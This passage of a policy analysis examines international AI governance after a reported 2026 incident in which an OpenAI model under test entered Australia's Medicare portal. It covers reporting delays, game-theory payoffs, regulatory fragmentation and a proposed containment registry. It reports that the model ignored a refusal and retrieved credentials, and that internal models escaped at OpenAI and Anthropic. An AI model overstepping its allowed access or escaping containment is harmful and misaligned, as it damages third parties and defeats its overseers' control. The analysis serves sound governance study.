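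Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the next few days from documents tabled in parliament. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated its impact low and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email. Australia was a founding member of the institutes' network, so its institute was an obvious place to send such a warning. But a minister's adviser had to ask that day whether anyone had involved the institute.

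OpenAI also missed an earlier chance to tell the government. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived, according to Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about the incident then.

The government learned of the intrusion 84 days after it happened. OpenAI did not record it for the first 55 days, until 12 August, and then knew about it for 29 days before the government did. A 72-hour reporting deadline starting on 12 August, like the one in New York's law, would have cut about 26 days from the second delay but would not have shortened the first.

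A first report may also be incomplete. OpenAI said in its email that there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys that let a user into a system). The later statement reproduced by IT-Online lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. A reporting rule should therefore require a quick first notice and a corrected account later.

The case shows what happens when no common duty to report exists, even between close allies. It isn't evidence that cooperation broke up, because no government had blocked the news. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that reporting such incidents was still up to them and that they would welcome being required to, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. OpenAI had commercial reasons to repair its relations with Australia, where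 it wants to build, but it would have had fewer reasons to report an intrusion in a country where it does no business.

Disclosing one incident can help people find others. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how OpenAI's account of its models' escape led Anthropic to look for escapes by its own models. The earliest one Anthropic found dated from April. The Hugging Face attack similarly led to the discovery in Australia.

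The victim and the developer may also hold different parts of the evidence. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and reported it to the police days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests, according to Fortune (2026). If the two companies had been in countries that did not share this kind of information, Hugging Face might never have learned who had attacked it, and OpenAI might not have looked for other victims.

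### Whether developers will move to lenient countries

A country that regulates AI strictly may lose investment to one that doesn't. Other governments then weaken their own rules to compete, until every country has less protection than it wanted. Australia seemed to be an example in December 2025. Its National AI Plan dropped a proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and made data-centre investment a priority, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. The plan gave the country's AI Safety Institute A$30 million but no legal powers.

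Australia's later conduct suggests that this pressure has limits. On 10 November 2026, the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator with power to impose large penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It did so even though OpenAI was helping to build a huge data centre near Sydney. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had apologised to Australian lawmakers in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. A company can't easily leave a country where it has begun to build, so large investments also give the host government some power over the company.

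A developer also gains little by moving if the law applies wherever it sells its models, as the EU's does. But the model that entered the Medicare portal was not for sale anywhere, and a developer could do its riskiest training in a lenient country and still sell the finished models in strict ones. The Australian review recommended that the government consider safety obligations at every stage of development, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Australian officials would need help from the developer or American authorities to enforce such obligations for a training run in California.

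### Distrust and restraint

In July 2026 employees of the largest AI companies signed a letter about slowing AI development, though they did not ask for an immediate halt. According to Notebookcheck, they wanted a way to coordinate a worldwide slowdown that others could verify, if AI systems begin to automate AI research. They said every company and country is under pressure not to ease off first. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, as quoted in 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it.

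In a second illustrative example, two states each choose strict or lax testing of frontier models. Strict testing takes time and money but makes a disaster less likely. The invented numbers in the table show how well one state does, depending on what the other chooses.

| Payoff to one state (illustrative) | The other state is strict | The other state is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Strict testing | 4 | 0 |
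| Lax testing | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best if both are strict. But a strict state that faces a lax one gets the worst result, because it takes on the burden of strict testing and is still exposed to the other's accidents. Let *p* be the probability one state gives to the other being strict. Strict testing then has an expected payoff of 4*p*, and lax testing has one of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Strict testing has the higher expected payoff only if *p* is above 2/3. If each state thinks the other is equally likely to be strict or lax, both will therefore choose lax testing, although both would prefer the strict outcome.

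Verification can solve this problem. If inspections or trustworthy audits raise one state's estimate of *p* from 0.5 to 0.8, strict testing has an expected payoff of 3.2, compared with 2.8 for lax testing. An incident channel does less to raise trust, because a state can report a few failures promptly and still test badly. But it can reduce the harm from misplaced trust. If early warnings raise the payoff of a strict state facing a lax one from 0 to 1, strict testing has the higher expected payoff once *p* is above 1/2.

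Now suppose that a lax state gains 5 instead of 3 when the other is strict, perhaps because leaders think a short lead in AI would bring lasting power. Lax testing then yields 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from strict testing for every possible value of *p*. Even a state that is certain the other will be strict does better by being lax, so neither perfect inspections nor a hotline would be enough without a penalty, such as losing access to chips or markets. A penalty of 2 restores the original payoffs if inspectors always catch the lax state, but it has to be 4 if they catch it only half the time.

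If states face the same choice repeatedly, a state that tests strictly can also deter cheating by threatening to turn lax for good if the other cheats. A state that cheats then gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 4 each time. Neither state gains by cheating if each values the next round at least one-third as much as the present one. The threat works only if the states can detect cheating, so verification is valuable even with the higher temptation to cheat. The threat fails if leaders believe that whoever wins the present round wins permanently.

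Nobody can measure these payoffs for the United States and China. Trump's talk of winning suggests that he thinks the temptation is large. OpenAI and Anthropic partly paused after the summer's incidents, which suggests that companies will sometimes accept a short delay without waiting for their rivals. But restraint can break down quickly when it depends on what competitors do. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy would allow it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without those safeguards.

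Uncertainty about the danger also makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players can avoid a simulated climate catastrophe by paying enough into a common fund. When they are unsure how much is enough, even players who want to cooperate contribute far less. AI developers likewise don't know which capability would make a model intolerably dangerous, so even those who are willing to stop may not know when.

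In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported that the signatories included senior Chinese scientists and employees of leading American developers, and predicted that American opposition would prevent an agreement. By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on any red lines.

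### Safety work that needs other countries

A split would affect some kinds of safety work more than others. The table sorts several kinds by how much they depend on cooperation between countries.

| Work | Dependence on other countries | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether a rival keeps its promises | Very high | The rival controls the evidence |
| Pre-release testing of foreign closed models | Very high | The developer, or its government, can refuse access |
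| Tracing an AI agent's attack to its source | High | The victim and the developer may be in different countries |
| Fixing flaws in widely used software | High | The same flaw exists almost everywhere |
| Testing safeguards in many languages | Moderate | Native speakers can test models with public weights without permission |
| Research on a developer's own models | Low | The company already has the models and the computers |
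| Building secure test environments | Low | Each developer can do it now |
| Rules for AI in hospitals, schools and banks | Low | National regulators already supervise these users |

Some of the most urgent work would still be possible after a split. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, which proposed an international body in October, acknowledges that some incidents were "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". A developer can repair a badly built test environment without a treaty, but it needs outside help to find out whether its agents have damaged a network in another country.

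Some of the safety work that depends least on governments still needs researchers to move between countries. A company with its own models and computers can study those models without foreign data, but it may lose experienced researchers if visa rules or security orders exclude foreigners. Smaller countries would suffer most from a split because few of them can afford to test models, investigate attacks and train specialists alone.

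### The case for accepting fragmentation

Some experts think governments should stop trying to prevent fragmentation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that global governance stopped being a realistic goal in 2025. It predicts that institutions that use AI will make the important decisions, such as banks approving loans, laboratories developing diagnostics and cities setting budgets. These institutions face different laws and needs, so one set of global rules would suit few of them.

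Fragmentation also allows experiments. Kerry and colleagues expect some governance projects to do better than anyone predicted and others to fail. If California requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and the EU gives most of that information to a regulator, researchers can study which approach reveals more of the dangerous models. A single global rule would prevent that comparison, and any mistake in it would apply everywhere.

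Several independent bodies are also more resilient than one. When the United States stopped supporting the International AI Safety Report, other governments kept it going. Kerry and colleagues add that political differences will limit what a body with very broad membership can agree on.

Existing courts and regulators can also enforce national law. Australia announced its new regulator less than seven weeks after it disclosed the Medicare incident, whereas treaties usually take years. The government may deliver less than it announced, because several of the recommendations it accepted are only that ministers "consider" new duties. But an Australian court could eventually fine a company, which no summit declaration allows.

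These are good arguments for different rules and several institutions, but they don't justify countries closing off their work from each other. Other countries learn little from an experiment if nobody can compare the results, and the Atlantic Council thinks comparison requires common categories for failures. A second institute protects other governments only if it shares its findings with them. The internet's many independent networks can exchange messages because they use the same protocols.

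The argument for supervising AI where it is used is convincing for a bank's lending system, which one national regulator can supervise. It is less convincing for a model that breaks into a foreign network during training, before any bank or hospital has bought it. And a national law alone would not have enabled Australia to find out what had happened inside an American company's computers. The strongest version of the case therefore allows for different rules and rival institutions, provided that countries still share tests and warnings.

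### Accepting one another's tests

Mutual recognition of test results would help small institutes most. Australia plans to have its AI Safety Institute assess models independently, but the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the government will find enough capable people. If Australia accepted some of UK AISI's results, its own specialists could focus on risks that the UK had not covered.

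If governments relied too heavily on one another's test results, they would create a new weakness. In the first example, if all five governments used one suite, the cost would fall to 9, but each would still miss the hazard one time in five. Using two different suites would double that cost but cut the chance of a miss to one in 25, if the suites' errors are independent. Governments should therefore accept foreign results but keep at least one alternative method. They should also check that the foreign test detects the same dangers as their own, even if it works differently.

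Mutual recognition also requires test results or certificates that other countries can accept, but UK AISI doesn't issue certificates, and American testing is voluntary and partly secret. An early agreement could cover less, such as accepting another institute's measurement of one ability, along with the test conditions and the number of runs. Regulators could then decide for themselves whether the result was good enough to allow a release.

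### Agreeing on what an incident is

Common definitions would take less work than mutual recognition and would probably be easier to agree on. Mengesha takes two models from other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so officials in different countries don't have to debate what a term means during an emergency. The International Health Regulations, which govern disease outbreaks, require countries to report certain events within a fixed time.

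AI incidents are harder to classify than either of these. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but then fails to improve itself. Officials might disagree about whether this is a near-miss, a theft or the start of a disaster. The Medicare case raises the same difficulty. Services Australia rated the impact as low, which was reasonable given the limited damage. But a model had ignored a refusal and entered a government server, which was serious even if it took little.

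A useful scale would rate the damage separately from what the model did against its instructions. A harmless escape would then rate low for damage and high for behaviour, and reports of it would still reach the researchers who need to know. If the two are combined, agencies will tend to set aside incidents that could warn them of something worse.

Governments also need to agree on who receives the report. OpenAI's email would have reached the right people sooner if Australia and the company had exchanged the names of duty officers beforehand. According to Head Topics, Australia plans to set a deadline for reports and give companies that meet it some protection from penalties. That protection should help, because a company that expects punishment for every disclosure may look less carefully for incidents.

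Mengesha goes further and proposes a register in which developers, cloud companies and public agencies say in advance what they would do in particular emergencies. For example, a cloud company might promise to cut off a customer's computers within an hour if an escaped model is running on them. Other organisations could plan around that promise, and drills would test whether it was realistic. The company might have to deposit money that it would lose if it failed to act. Companies would probably resist, because such plans limit their freedom and reveal what they are willing to sacrifice.

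### The scientists' international body

dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports that 463 people signed the scientists' open letter of 13 October 2026. The body they proposed would keep a registry of containment failures and standardise safer ways to give models internet access. Until those standards exist, developers would "air-gap" models capable of cyberattacks, cutting them off from outside networks.

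*400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026) reports that a University of Toronto professor said models' escapes during tests were the direct reason for the letter. An air gap would have kept OpenAI's model out of the Medicare portal, but it would also have prevented the model from doing its task, which was to find information online. Developers could train such models on stored copies of websites, though these would go out of date and wouldn't behave like real ones. The proposed standards for safe internet access may therefore be more useful in the long run than the air gap.

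The body would have a narrower task than the international body another group of scientists proposed in 2024. That earlier body would have made sure countries register models, disclose information about them and set tripwires for danger, according to Fortune (2024). The new proposal focuses on containment and failures, so governments could accept it more easily.

The leading companies may not oppose it. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome compulsory reporting in Australia. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a separate standards body in July, and 6abc reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea. SiliconANGLE reports that the US government would help launch the body, while 6abc calls it international. Washington might accept an American-led body more readily than one that could criticise American companies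 from outside.

Governments are much less united. The EU's technology commissioner considers the AI Act sufficient, according to Report. The Act can require a developer to report a serious incident to European officials, but it doesn't guarantee that Australia will hear about an incident in Canberra. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has discussed an "international technology stability board", so at least one government is considering something similar. The Trump administration opposes global regulation of AI, and its support would matter most because the known escapes involved American companies.

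Even with American support, the body would depend on others for information. It could not have recorded the Medicare incident during the 55 days when neither OpenAI nor the government had noticed it. A member state could also hide an incident that embarrassed it or revealed a military project. In the example of the two states, a registry would give each state some evidence of the other's failures but couldn't prove that the other was testing strictly.

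A smaller group could start without the United States. Australia intends to introduce its AI bill in 2027, and the bill could require companies to send a copy of each report to a registry shared with Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU. Their markets are large enough to make most developers comply, and the governments could keep technical details secret until the developer had fixed the flaw. They could first check whether their definitions would have put each known case from 2026, including the one in Australia, in the same category.
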